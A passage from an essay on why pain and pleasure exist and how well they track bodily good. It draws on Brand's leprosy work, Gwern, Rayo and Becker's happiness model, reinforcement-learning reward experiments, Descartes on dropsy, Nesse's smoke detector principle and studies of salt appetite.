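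Tomasik also considers the brain. A nerve cell can't fire at a negative rate, so a single system that signalled both good and bad would have to fire constantly at a middle rate to have room to go down. Two systems, one for rewards and one for punishments, could save energy by staying inactive most of the time. This explains fairly well why evolution might not have produced Philo's arrangement, in which animals would spend energy on enjoyment at every moment. It doesn't explain why activity in the punishment system should feel bad, and Tomasik remains unsure whether the pole-balancing program suffers, enjoys itself or does neither.

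### An artificial pain system

The surgeon Paul Brand had a practical reason to ask whether a warning could work without hurting. He treated people with leprosy, whose hands and feet were often badly deformed. According to Hektoen International (2017), he saw them walk on feet with terrible wounds and reach into live coals without flinching. Brand came to think that the disease destroyed the nerves, and that patients then injured themselves because they felt no pain to make them stop. Doctors at the time believed that leprosy made flesh rot and fall off. The International Leprosy Association credits Brand with pioneering the idea that the loss of fingers and toes was due entirely to infection and was therefore preventable.

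By the 1980s Brand was directing part of the research at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, according to the foreword to his *Pain the Gift Nobody Wants* (1993). He spent years trying to develop what amounted to a pain prosthesis for patients: gloves and socks with sensors that measured heat and pressure, and a computer that warned the wearer when either became dangerous. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern summarises the outcome in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on brought an immediate benefit. Brand's team then added electric shocks, but patients switched the system off before doing something dangerous and switched it on again afterwards.

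Like Locke's drunkard, the patients who ignored the warnings knew about the harm but felt no uneasiness that would make them stop.

The second result suggests that pain alone doesn't make a warning effective, because the electric shocks hurt and still didn't work. Unlike people with healthy nerves, the patients could turn the warning off. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a warning has to be hard to escape than that it has to be painful. It leaves open whether an unpleasant buzz that nobody could silence would have worked just as well. The evidence is also anecdotal, since it comes from Brand's recollections and has no comparison group.

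Another way around the problem is to let the wearer act on the warning later. Sudesh Sivarasu, a biomedical engineer at the University of Cape Town, later developed a glove whose fabric senses temperature, pressure, roughness and humidity. According to UCT News' *Dr Sudesh Sivarasu*, it records where pressure builds up while the wearer cooks or cuts wood, which shows where ulcers are likely to develop. Mining Weekly's *Smart glove helps leprosy patients* reports tests at a hospital in New Delhi. The wearer doesn't have to put down the axe when a warning arrives, because she can use the record for prevention later, when she has no competing task. This may suit injuries that develop slowly, like pressure sores, but it won't prevent a burn from a hot pan.

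### People who feel no pain

A few people lack pain from birth. Some have congenital insensitivity, which means they don't properly register a harmful stimulus. Others have congenital indifference and feel something when they are hurt but don't mind it. Writers often mix up the two terms. The second condition is closer to the neutral warning discussed here.

Brand described a patient named Tanya who seems to have had a warning that didn't hurt. She felt a tingling when she burned herself or bit a finger, so she could tell that she was injured, but she rather enjoyed the feeling and had no reason to care about the injury. As a toddler she bit off the tip of a finger and painted with the blood. She learned to get her way by pretending to bite herself, because her parents gave in at once. She stepped on nails and left them in, and she walked on twisted ankles until the joints were ruined. By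 age 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

Much of the damage in such cases is less dramatic. Gwern quotes the pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall on "Miss C.", who burned herself by kneeling on a hot radiator to look out of a window and also had serious disease of the knees, hips and spine. Her surgeon thought the joint disease developed because she didn't shift her weight when standing or turn over in her sleep, as most people do when a position becomes uncomfortable. Healthy people also limp after a sprain, which lets the joint recover. Pain often protects us without our noticing, through discomforts so slight that we would hardly call them warnings.

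Insensitivity to pain varies in severity. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with unusual mutations, often smelled her skin burning before she noticed the burn, and reported no pain from the arthritic hip she had replaced at 65. Her life was otherwise fairly ordinary. Doctors may never see people with milder forms, so the published cases probably make life without pain look more uniformly disastrous than it is.

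These cases are good evidence for Locke's claim that pain helps to preserve the body. They are weaker evidence against Philo, because none of these people had the replacement for pain that he proposed. Tanya's pleasure didn't fall when she trod on a nail. To test Philo's idea, we would need someone who felt no pain but whose pleasure fell whenever she was injured and returned only when she looked after the wound. The cases show that something has to motivate us to protect ourselves, but not whether it has to be pain.

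### Why we can't switch it off

Gwern argues that pain has to be hard to override because our plans are unreliable. He discusses a creature, which he takes from the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, that enjoys whatever its plan requires. If it needs to cross burning sand to reach water, running across the sand feels good. But suppose the water isn't there, or the sand is hotter than expected. The creature may go on happily until it is crippled, because its feelings come from the same plan that contains the mistake. Pain is useful, on this view, because it depends on the state of the skin and muscles and not on what we believe about the journey. It keeps adding a cost to the plan until we have a good enough reason to pay it or change our minds. (Gwern fits this into a wider theory about fast learning processes that slower ones keep in check, such as learning within a life and natural selection.)

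He claims that pain has to be hard to override, though not impossible, since creatures like us would otherwise override it out of curiosity or impatience, as Brand's patients did. People do accept vaccinations, and a few have sawn off a trapped hand to save their lives. Athletes play through injuries and sometimes end their careers by doing so.

This account convincingly explains why pain is insistent, but Philo can accept it. A fall in pleasure could depend on the state of the skin just as pain does, and could be just as hard to ignore. Gwern would probably answer that such a fall *is* pain, because he holds that the motivation itself makes pain feel as it does, and that a pain without motivation isn't what we mean by the word. In that case, he and Philo disagree about little except what to call such a fall.

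Some people who take morphine after a pain has begun report that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. People have said the same after a lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. These reports are some evidence for Gwern's view that the insistence is separable from the sensation, but they count against his definition of pain, because these patients still call what they feel pain.

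Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) begin *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* by criticizing evolutionary explanations in general, arguing that it isn't enough to say that animals that feel pain are better motivated. The preprint, *A possible evolutionary function of pain and other affective dimensions*, points out that engineers can tie motivation directly to outcomes with a reward function, so it isn't obvious what feelings would add.

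Their own proposal is a model of costly signalling. The mind contains several "actors", processes that each propose something to do, and a critic that evaluates the results. The actors bid for control of the body, and pain reflects the cost the system charges for bids to keep them honest. Suppose that tending a burn is worth 8 to the animal and eating is worth 3. If bids cost nothing, the eating process may as well bid 100, and the bids carry no information. If a bid of 8 costs 8, only the burn process has a reason to make it.

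This offers a reason why a warning should carry a penalty, which the other accounts mostly assume. But the processes in an animal's brain live or die together, so it isn't clear why they would exaggerate, although separately trained parts of a learning system might well do so. A programmer could also penalize bids by subtracting numbers, and we have no more reason to think that this subtraction hurts than that a negative reward does. Kolodny and colleagues have found a possible function for the penalty, but they still need to show that only a feeling can serve it.

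Other accounts have the same gap. *The value of consciousness* proposes that feelings evolved to signal the approximate adaptive value of a state to the creature in it, so that an animal can avoid injury without understanding how injury affects its chances of reproducing. That seems a plausible description of what feelings do, but The Open University's teaching material on consciousness notes that a sensory state could cause a reaction without feeling like anything, and that someone could program a robot to avoid things in this way. If this means that the feeling is a by-product with no effects of its own, then natural selection couldn't have favoured pain because it hurts, and it would be a remarkable coincidence that injuries hurt and meals don't.

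### More pain than the job requires

The strength of pain often doesn't match the danger, and pain often continues after we have done what we can, though we might expect otherwise if it exists to protect us. The Spectator (1969) reports that a surgeon can burn a loop of a conscious patient's intestine with a hot wire and the patient feels nothing, but a blocked intestine can cause agony. This difference makes sense, since blockage is a common danger to the intestine and hot wires never were. But the article also describes pressure on nerves near the spine, which causes pain out of all proportion to the injury, and it compares pain to an alarm that is difficult to switch off once it has given its warning.

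As another example, Tomasik observes that burning to death feels much worse than freezing to death, and that both feel worse than a heart attack in one's sleep, although the animal loses its life in all three cases. He suggests that the pain of fire has little to do with death. Fire does damage quickly, so touching it has to hurt a great deal. Feeling less pain would not have helped a dying animal survive or reproduce, so natural selection did not reduce the pain of burning to death.

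Gwern's argument explains some of this excess. If people could turn off their pain once they thought they had understood the warning, they would often be wrong, as Brand's patients were. Pain that lasts after an injury can also be useful, because it keeps us from walking on a broken leg. So pain that we can't turn off may be worth having even though it sometimes lasts too long.

This is a better defence of natural selection than of Locke's maker. Natural selection favours what usually helped in the past, and it can't make exceptions for individual patients. A wise and powerful maker could have kept the alarm out of our control and still made it stop when it was no longer useful. Philo's fourth complaint is that nature's useful arrangements often run to excess, as when rain becomes a flood. A blocked intestine fits his complaint well. Before surgeons could operate on it, patients felt agony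 that signalled a serious problem they could usually do little about. Leibniz himself admitted that we cannot avoid many of the evils that hurt us.

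## What would natural selection make pleasure and pain measure?

Philo's complaints don't refute Locke's observation that injuries usually hurt and that food usually pleases the hungry. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", explained this pattern without appealing to a wise maker. In the second edition of his *Principles of Psychology* (1870), he defined a pleasure as a feeling we try to bring about and keep, and a pain as one we try to get rid of and keep away. He argued that animals that enjoyed what injured them would seek it out and die, while animals with safer tastes would survive and pass those tastes on. After many generations, the remaining animals would mostly enjoy what kept them alive.

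Spencer's explanation needs only that animals differ in what they enjoy, that their young inherit the differences, and that enjoyment affects what an animal does. It leads us to expect pleasure and pain to match benefit and harm well only where a poor match would have left our ancestors with fewer descendants.

### Does the feeling do anything?

The American psychologist William James used the same fit to argue that feelings affect behaviour. His *Principles of Psychology* (1890) attacks the theory that people are automata whose feelings accompany the workings of the brain without influencing them. He wrote that an animal that enjoyed suffocating would live for four or five minutes if the pleasure made it put its head under water. But if feelings had no effects, burning might thrill us and breathing might be agony, and we would behave exactly as we do now. Since our feelings are not mismatched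 in this way, James concluded that they influence what we do.

He knew of exceptions, such as drunkenness, which many people enjoy even though it harms them. He replied that the exceptions are experiences that are either not vital or not universal. He added that if every river ran with alcohol, people would have evolved either to hate it or to drink it safely.

A defender of the automaton theory can answer that selection shaped the brain state that makes us withdraw from fire, and that a law of nature attaches a feeling to that state. This explains why we withdraw, but it doesn't answer James's question of why the law attaches pain to that state rather than delight. The pairing is no coincidence if, as Gwern thinks, a state hurts because of the way it motivates us. Burning could not then have felt delightful and still driven us away. James's argument is therefore strong against people who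 think feelings are separate from what the brain does and have no effects. It gives the rest of us no reason to think feelings are accurate about anything except what mattered to selection.

### Fitness, health and well-being

Selection favours an inherited taste if it raised fitness on average in the conditions of the time, even if it also harmed health. Males of the antechinus, a small Australian marsupial, mate so intensively in their single breeding season that their immune systems collapse, and they all die within weeks. Selection still favours whatever drives them to do this, because it helps them leave more offspring.

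People can have other combinations of the three. A nun may be healthy and contented but have no children. A mountaineer may lose her toes to frostbite on a climb that she considers the best thing she ever did. According to a desire theory, the climb may have improved her life, although it improved neither her health nor her reproductive fitness. Selection could only have favoured the more general dispositions behind these satisfactions, such as a liking for company or for mastering something difficult. It would have favoured them because they used to help people reproduce, not because the satisfactions were good for either woman.

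Selection has also had little opportunity to make pain informative in old age, because the pains of an eighty-year-old's hip have had little effect on how many descendants anyone left. Tastes that suited a world where sugar was scarce persist now that it is cheap.

Roughly, natural selection should make pleasure and pain track past fitness. This is only an approximation, because a feeling exactly proportional to fitness might be a poor guide to action.

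### A scale with limited room

The economists Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring tool that a creature uses to rank its possible actions. In a 2005 draft, they describe a forager looking for fruit. She can see which trees are full and where the dangers are, details that no inherited instruction could have anticipated. So they suppose that her happiness depends on how much fruit she finds, not on the route she takes. Fruit stands for all the tangible goals that used to promote reproduction, such as wealth, health, sex and the welfare of friends and kin.

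They assume that happiness has a lowest and a highest level, which we can call 0 and 1, because a body can produce only so much feeling. They also assume that the forager can't rank two options if the levels of happiness she expects from them are too close. A wider range or the ability to detect smaller differences would presumably require more energy.

Suppose the smallest difference she can notice is 0.05. If her scale covers harvests from 0 to 100 units, each unit adds 0.01 to her happiness, so she can't detect a gap of less than 5 units. If the scale covers only the 10 units from 44 to 54, each unit adds 0.1, and she can detect a gap of half a unit. But she can no longer distinguish between harvests of 70 and 90, because both give her the maximum. *The evolution of happiness* (Collins, 2013) reports that the economist Arthur Robson compared this to a voltmeter. If the range is too high,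 the needle barely moves, and if it is too low, the needle goes straight to the end of the dial.

The example so far ignores luck. The forager chooses an action before she knows the harvest, so she compares the happiness she can expect on average. Let $V(y)$ be her happiness with a harvest of $y$, and let $f$ give the probability density of each harvest under each choice. The difference she has to notice is

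$$E[V\mid\text{best}]-E[V\mid\text{worse}]=\int V(y)\,\big[f(y\mid\text{best})-f(y\mid\text{worse})\big]\,dy$$

This is largest when $V$ is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, so she should feel as good as possible after any harvest that is more likely under the best choice, and as bad as possible after any other. Rayo and Becker assume that luck makes moderate harvests more common than extreme ones, which means the two densities cross only once, between the two averages. The best function is therefore a single step at that crossing. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks towards zero, the step moves to her reference point, which is the harvest she should expect if she chooses well.

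Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tree yields 50 units on average and another 48, and that luck makes each yield vary normally around its average with a standard deviation of 10. The broad scale gives expected happiness of 0.50 and 0.48, a difference too small for her to detect. With a step at 49, she would be happy after 54% of her visits to the better tree and 46% of her visits to the worse one, a difference of 0.08, which she can detect. A steep scale helps only if its step is near the average yields she is comparing. With a step at 80, she would almost never be happy at either tree and couldn't tell them apart.

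The step can be a little less abrupt. The scale from 44 to 54 also gives a difference of nearly 0.08, because luck already blurs anything finer. Rayo and Becker also get a sheer step partly because they assume that all feelings within the bounds put the same strain on the body. If they assume instead that stronger feelings cause more strain, they usually get an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the reference point, but if the strain rises with the square of the feeling's strength, they get a straight line. Every version still has a reference point. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2004) has one too, though its forager makes small random errors when she compares her options, instead of having a fixed threshold.

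### Habituation and comparison with peers

If the forest becomes richer, a step at 50 stops being useful, because good and bad choices both make the forager happy. The reference point has to move with what she could have achieved. Rayo and Becker show that two familiar patterns in how people feel follow from this.

The first is habituation. Suppose conditions last from one season to the next, apart from some random change, and the forager always chooses well. Then last season's harvest is the best prediction of this season's, and it becomes her reference point. If her harvest rises from 40 to 60, she is happy. The next season, a harvest of 55 makes her unhappy, although it would have delighted her the season before. When present conditions predict future ones less directly, the best reference point is a weighted average of several past harvests, so she gets used to changes more slowly.

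Comparison with peers has a similar explanation. Suppose a drought cuts everyone's harvest, and the forager brings home 35 units while the others average 30. Her 35 probably reflects good choices, even though it would be a poor result in a normal year. Subtracting her peers' average removes the effect of the drought and gives her better information about her own decisions. Companies do something similar when they pay salespeople for their performance relative to colleagues.

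If conditions both persist and affect everyone, the two effects combine. Let $y_t$ be the forager's harvest in season $t$ and $\bar y_t$ the average of her peers. In the simplest case, her reference point is

$$\hat y_t = y_{t-1} + \bar y_t - \bar y_{t-1}$$

Suppose she always harvests 50, and her peers do too until their harvests jump permanently to 70. In the season of the jump, her reference point is $50+70-50=70$, so her 50 makes her miserable. One season later, her reference point is $50+70-70=50$, and she has recovered without gathering any more fruit. The model's most distinctive prediction is that people should get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own, so a neighbour who has always been richer should bother us less than one who has just overtaken us.

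Happiness is therefore a poor measure of absolute success. If good and bad surprises are equally common, the forager is happy half the time, whether her usual harvest is 20 units or 200. Her happiness can still guide her choices, because she compares all her options with the same reference point. But if someone asks how happy she is, her answer mainly reflects her recent luck. Collins points out that this could also explain why richer people are somewhat happier in surveys taken at a single time, since they are more likely to have had good luck recently.

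A forager who understood her own psychology might consider slacking this season to lower next season's standard. In the simplest case, giving up one unit now would lower next season's standard by one unit, which isn't worth it if she values later happiness any less than present happiness. If her standard depends on the conditions and not on what she gathered, slacking doesn't lower it. Rayo and Becker cite psychologists who found that people underestimate how far they will adapt. If so, the idea of slacking to lower the standard may never occur to them.

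The model's fit with surveys of income and happiness is uncertain. Rayo and Becker rely on the Easterlin paradox, the claim that average happiness hardly rises as a country gets richer. If that is right, people compare themselves mainly with their peers. Suppose the reference point rises by 0.9 for each extra unit that peers earn now and by 0.8 for each extra unit the person earned in the past. If everyone's income rose permanently by one unit, the reference point would rise by 1.7 and people would end up unhappier, unless their peers' past income lowered the reference point by at least 0.7. This supports the model's prediction that we get used to our neighbours' success. But Collins notes arguments that the paradox is an artefact of measuring happiness on a bounded scale, and thinks the model may need adjusting if they are right.

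It is also doubtful that the model applies to bodily pain. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, ties emotions such as joy and distress to unexpected gains and losses, much as Daswani and Leike do with happiness, but he treats pain, hunger and sweetness as hard-wired signals whose meaning doesn't change. Rayo and Becker's reasoning suggests why emotions and these signals might differ. A flame damages the skin as much in a good year as in a bad one, and we can't learn anything about our own burns from our neighbours', so there is no shared luck to subtract.

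### The best reward for a limited learner

Rayo and Becker's forager knows how likely each outcome is. Most animals have to learn this, and a reward that ranks actions well for an expert may teach a beginner badly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, describe the problem of choosing a reward for such a learner. They take a learning agent $A$, a range of environments it might live in, and a fitness function $F$ that scores its whole life. The agent never sees its score. It learns only from its reward $r$, and each possible reward leads to a different life history $h$. The optimal reward is the one whose learner gets the highest fitness on average:

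$$r^*=\arg\max_r\;\mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\mid A\text{ learns from }r\big]$$

The search includes fitness itself as a candidate reward, so the optimal reward can't do worse on average than fitness. The question is when another reward does better.

In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lived in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry, and a meal satisfied it for one step. Water earned it no fitness, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The locations of food and water varied from one environment to another, so the animal had to learn them. Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

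| State of the animal | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The animal was nearly always hungry, so the first two rows mattered most. They give it a small penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on its fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards kept the animal's thirst quenched far more of the time but left it eating too little.

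The penalty helps because the animal learns from it immediately that drinking was worthwhile, instead of having to work this out from meals it eats later. An animal that lived long enough in an unchanging world could work it out from the meals, and rewarding fitness alone would be enough. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* quotes the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who make the same point about people. They argue that we desire food and sex because we don't fully understand how the world works, and that if we did, a desire to maximise our number of descendants would serve evolution better.

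A second experiment involved a more serious limitation. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only when it reached the right spot. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its movements carefully, but its model of the world couldn't represent where it had already looked, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. When its reward was fitness, it ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 60. With the best reward, which was mostly for doing things it hadn't done recently, the bird ate about 409, because curiosity made up for the defect in its planning.

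The best reward can favour behaviour that has no present use. In another of the experiments, animals could open boxes, but the boxes contained no food until halfway through the animals' lives. The best reward still slightly favoured opening boxes before then, and animals that had "played" with them were ready when the food arrived.

These results suggest that natural selection need not make pleasure and pain measure fitness. Thirst in the first experiment did not measure it, and the bird's curiosity was even less directly related to it. Each reward was good because of the behaviour a particular learner acquired from it, so a bird that could remember where it had looked would need a different reward.

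### Learning from dissatisfaction

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, apply this method to habituation and comparison. They give simulated agents a reward with three parts:

$$f=w_1 r+w_2(r-Q)+w_3(r-\rho)$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $Q$ is what the agent has learned to expect from its action, and $\rho$ (rho) is an aspiration level, a standard the designer sets. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration levels that led agents to collect the most task reward. An agent that used only the second part reacted to how the reward differed from what it expected, and one that used only the third reacted to how the reward differed from its standard.

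In a small maze with food in one place, agents that used only the standard collected an average of 2,097 units over 2,500 steps, compared with 1,322 for agents that learned from the task reward alone. To see why, consider a corridor of four squares where food in the last square is worth 1, the other squares are worth 0, and the aspiration level is 0.95. The first square gives the agent −0.95. Its estimate for the next square, which it hasn't visited, is still 0, so it moves on, and this repeats until it reaches the food. An agent without a standard has the same estimate for every empty square, so it wanders among them.

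The "comparison" in this experiment subtracts 0.95 from every reward, which is the same kind of shift as in Philo's proposal, only downwards. That shift left the best policy unchanged in an endless task, but here it speeds up learning, because the agent's first estimates are all 0 and any place that falls short of the standard soon looks worse than an unknown one. Dubey and his co-authors report that they couldn't reduce comparison to optimistic first estimates. For a fixed standard in an endless task, however, the two are algebraically equivalent if the first estimates are raised by exactly $\rho/(1-\gamma)$. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a standard of 0.95, the estimates would start at 95. So a maker who wanted animals to explore could have given them high initial expectations instead of lowering their rewards, although they would be just as disappointed on Daswani and Leike's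 definition of happiness.

Adaptive expectations shift rewards by a varying amount, and they helped agents when the environment changed. In another version of the maze, the food moved every 1,250 steps. Agents that learned only from the task reward collected 840 units, those that used only expectations collected 1,483, those that used only the standard collected 2,669, and those that used both collected 2,846. An agent that keeps receiving a full reward of 1 at the food eventually values that spot at 100, so it waits there a long time when the food disappears. With both expectations and a standard, the value settles at about 1, and the agent soon leaves.

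Dissatisfaction also had drawbacks. In a larger maze, eating sent the agent to another part of the maze. Agents with a fixed standard sometimes learned to avoid the food because the places where they ended up seemed so bad. Adding expectations corrected this by rewarding the agent when those places turned out less bad than it had learned to expect. In a choice among ten nearly identical options, comparison didn't improve performance and lowered the agents' subjective reward, which Dubey and colleagues use as a rough measure of happiness. When the options kept changing, the most successful agents had a standard that rose continually, so by this measure they became less happy as they collected more.

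Dubey and colleagues suggest that comparison could have evolved because it helps learning, whether or not animals have the limits that Rayo and Becker assume. Their simulated agents do benefit from comparison without those limits, but they have other limits. They explore mostly at random and can't track their own uncertainty. In a choice among ten options with fixed average payoffs, a common algorithm that tracks its uncertainty collected 4,876 units, compared with 4,796 for the best comparing agents and 4,384 for agents without a standard of comparison. (The comparing agents did better than this algorithm after a sudden change, which it was not designed to handle.) So comparison partly makes up for poor exploration, much as curiosity did for the bird.

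### A slow process and a fast one

In all these models, a slow outer process selects a signal, and a fast inner process learns or chooses by it. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains why both are useful with the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owners make millions of decisions, and that single outcome hardly shows which ones were mistakes. An animal gets similarly poor feedback from reproduction. It may have only a few offspring and can't tell which of its thousands of meals made the difference, but how pleasant the food tastes gives it feedback after every bite.

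The outer process is slower than the inner one, but it responds to what happened to the animals' descendants, while the inner process can go wrong whenever the signal does. The two also store different information. In the experiment with food and water, the search over rewards found that thirst was worth avoiding everywhere, and each animal then learned where its own water was.

Gwern adds that the outer process works only if the things it selects vary and copy themselves reliably. He argues that companies vary but don't copy themselves reliably, which is why the best-run ones don't multiply and take over. Genes do both, so natural selection could have produced signals like pleasure and pain.

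Natural selection may not have found the best solution. Dubey and colleagues tested more than a thousand combinations of weights and kept the best, whereas natural selection makes small changes to what already exists and can get stuck at a solution that is merely better than its neighbours. Rayo and Becker avoid this problem by studying cases where only one solution is better than its neighbours. They also say that their model applies to people today only as far as we have kept the traits of our hunter-gatherer ancestors. Collins objects to their description of nature as a principal who hires the individual as an agent. Biologists don't usually reason this way, and he doubts that the metaphor is worth the extra complication.

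Both models aim to explain habits of feeling that psychologists had already described, so their success is only modest evidence for them. Testing predictions on which they differ would provide better evidence. Dubey and colleagues' model predicts that comparison helps most while people are still exploring an unfamiliar or changing situation, whereas Rayo and Becker's predicts that it remains useful to experts, who still have to notice small differences. By following the same people and their neighbours for several years, researchers could also test Rayo and Becker's claim that envy fades even when the envious person's own income stays the same.

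Such a test would still have to distinguish wanting from liking, and Dubey and colleagues admit that they blurred the two. Someone who gets used to a higher income may enjoy it as much as ever but want more.

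## How often do pleasure and pain misreport what is good for the body?

A feeling that natural selection favoured because it usually helped can still be wrong in a particular case. René Descartes wrote about such errors in 1641, almost fifty years before Locke's *Essay*. He believed that God had made us and would not deceive us, so he had to explain why our feelings sometimes mislead us about our bodies.

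### Thirst in a man with dropsy

In the sixth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes says that we have sensations so that the mind can know what is good or bad for the whole person, mind and body together. He starts with an easy case, in which someone eats a poisoned dish because it tastes good, and may die. The eater wants the pleasant taste, which the dish really has, and doesn't know about the poison, so Descartes thinks the case shows only that we are not omniscient.

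Dropsy, the old name for a build-up of fluid in the body, is harder to excuse. The patient's dry throat makes him want to drink, but drinking will make him worse. Descartes rejects the excuse that illness has corrupted the patient's nature, because a sick man is as much God's creature as a healthy one. He compares the patient to a badly made clock, which obeys the laws of nature as exactly as a good one does. We call the clock faulty only because it isn't the clock we wanted. We could say the same about the patient's dry throat if he were just a machine. But Descartes holds that he is a mind joined to a body, and that for such a being to feel thirsty when drink would hurt him is "really an error of nature".

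Descartes attributes the error to the way nerves work. He pictures a nerve as a cord running from the foot to the brain. If something pulls the cord anywhere along its length, the end in the brain moves in the same way, and each movement there can produce only one sensation. So a disturbance in the leg or the back can feel exactly like an injury to the foot. This would also explain the pain that amputees told him they still felt in a missing arm or leg.

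Descartes argues that since each movement in the brain produces only one sensation, the best sensation for it to produce is the one most useful for preserving a healthy body. For example, if 990 out of 1,000 such movements come from injuries to the foot and 10 from somewhere higher up the nerve, a sensation of pain in the foot would be wrong 10 times, while a sensation of pain in the back would be wrong at least 990 times. He likewise argues that it is better for thirst to mislead people with dropsy than to mislead everyone else.

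This argument defends a general rule, not every signal the rule produces. A patient with dropsy still harms himself by drinking, even if thirst serves other people well, and every pain an amputee feels in a missing foot is a false alarm about the foot. Patterson (2016), in *Descartes on the Errors of the Senses*, notes that Descartes implies both that it is better to design the system for the healthy body and that the circumstances it suits are more common. If most people had dropsy, only the first claim would still support the rule. Descartes also doesn't explain why the brain should have so few movements available, so Hume's Philo could ask why the maker didn't add one more for dropsy.

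Heart failure causes much of what doctors used to call dropsy. A weak heart pumps too little blood into the arteries, which triggers the same hormones as a loss of fluid. These hormones make the kidneys retain salt and water, and they make the patient thirsty. The thirst mechanism itself works normally. It responds to poor circulation, which in a healthy person is usually due to dehydration but in this patient is due to the weak heart.

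### The smoke detector principle

Descartes compares how often different rules would mislead us, but some errors do far more harm than others. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) takes this difference into account. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast, because they could die if it failed to go off in a fire. Nesse argues that pain, vomiting, coughing and anxiety work the same way.

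Suppose that responding to a possible danger costs $C$ and that the response completely prevents a harm of size $H$. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real. Responding costs $C$ every time, and ignoring the danger costs $pH$ on average. So it pays to respond when

$$pH > C, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

With $C = 1$ and $H = 100$, the threshold is 1 in 100. In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, which gives the same threshold. If the animal runs from 100 noises, each with a 1% chance of being a lion, then on average it will run unnecessarily 99 times, and the 10,000 calories it uses will equal the harm it avoids.

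Nesse's conclusion that 99% of responses will be false alarms holds only for noises exactly at the threshold. If the animal hears 100 noises that each have a 1% chance of being a lion and 100 that each have a 50% chance, it should run from all 200. About 51 of them will be lions, so about 75% of its responses will be false alarms. As Nesse says, with sharper hearing the animal could tell lions from wind more easily and run less often without taking more risk. The formula also assumes that running always works. If running prevented only half the harm, the threshold would double to 2%.

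So even a long run of false alarms doesn't show that an alarm is badly set. As *The evolution of personality disorders* explains, natural selection reduces the net harm from mistakes rather than their number, and an amount of fear that a doctor would call excessive may be normal by that standard. But harm in the formula means lost fitness. The misery of a panic attack counts only as far as it uses up energy or otherwise leaves the animal with fewer offspring, so a threshold could be ideal for fitness and still make someone's life wretched.

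The principle is also too easy to apply after the fact. Nobody has measured $C$ and $H$ for a backache, and with the right guesses almost any number of false alarms will look sensible. Nesse uses the principle more cautiously, to explain why doctors can usually block pain or a cough safely. He notes occasional drastic exceptions, such as pneumonia in patients whose cough doctors suppressed too much after surgery.

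Some errors have causes other than where the threshold is set. An animal with a damaged ear may hear rustling when nothing has moved, or fail to hear a real lion. Phantom pain is a similar false alarm, caused by a changed nervous system, while people born without pain miss real injuries. A hazard may also be undetectable, as when a snake makes no sound and even an animal with perfect hearing and a perfect threshold can't hear it.

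Finally, the surroundings may change. Suppose most of the lions leave, and a noise that used to mean a 1% chance of a lion now means 0.1%. The animal still runs. Its alarm may be working properly, and was set correctly for the place where its ancestors lived. But by running from 1,000 noises, the animal now loses 1,000 of the units above and prevents a single harm of 100. *Evolutionary psychiatry* makes this argument about people, whose alarms evolved among greater dangers than most of us now face and so produce many more false positives.

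### Appetites that follow the body's needs

The best evidence that feelings track bodily need comes from experiments that change the need and keep the stimulus the same. In one, Michel Cabanac found that orange syrup smelled less pleasant to people after they drank glucose. In another, he found that people whose bodies were too warm enjoyed putting a hand in cold water, while people who were chilled found the same water unpleasant. The skin was equally cold in both cases, so the pleasure depended on what the cold would do for the rest of the body. Other researchers have since found the effect for many foods and smells, although most of these studies are small, and the food experiments concern the last meal more than a person's needs over months.

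Salt is a harder test because a shortage of sodium can be fatal. In the 1930s the American biologist Curt Richter removed the adrenal glands of rats, which made them lose sodium in their urine. Rats given only ordinary food died within days, but many that could also drink salt water drank large amounts of it and lived. In 1940 Richter and the physician Lawson Wilkins described a boy of three and a half who ate salt by the spoonful. Doctors put him on a normal hospital diet, and he died within a week. They then found that disease had destroyed his adrenal glands.

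Rats that lack sodium can want salt before learning that it makes them feel better, as Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed in 2013. They taught rats that the appearance of one lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated the water and kept away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, a state the animals had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it before they had tasted any salt in their new state. Neuroscientists have since traced part of the appetite for salt to cells in the brainstem that respond to a hormone the body releases when sodium is low.

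Salt appetite is much less accurate about an excess of salt than about a shortage. The World Health Organization recommends less than 2 grams of sodium a day and estimates that adults eat more than twice that on average. Too much salt raises blood pressure over many years without making a meal taste any worse. Salt was probably scarce for most of our ancestors, so natural selection would have favored preventing a shortage over preventing an excess.

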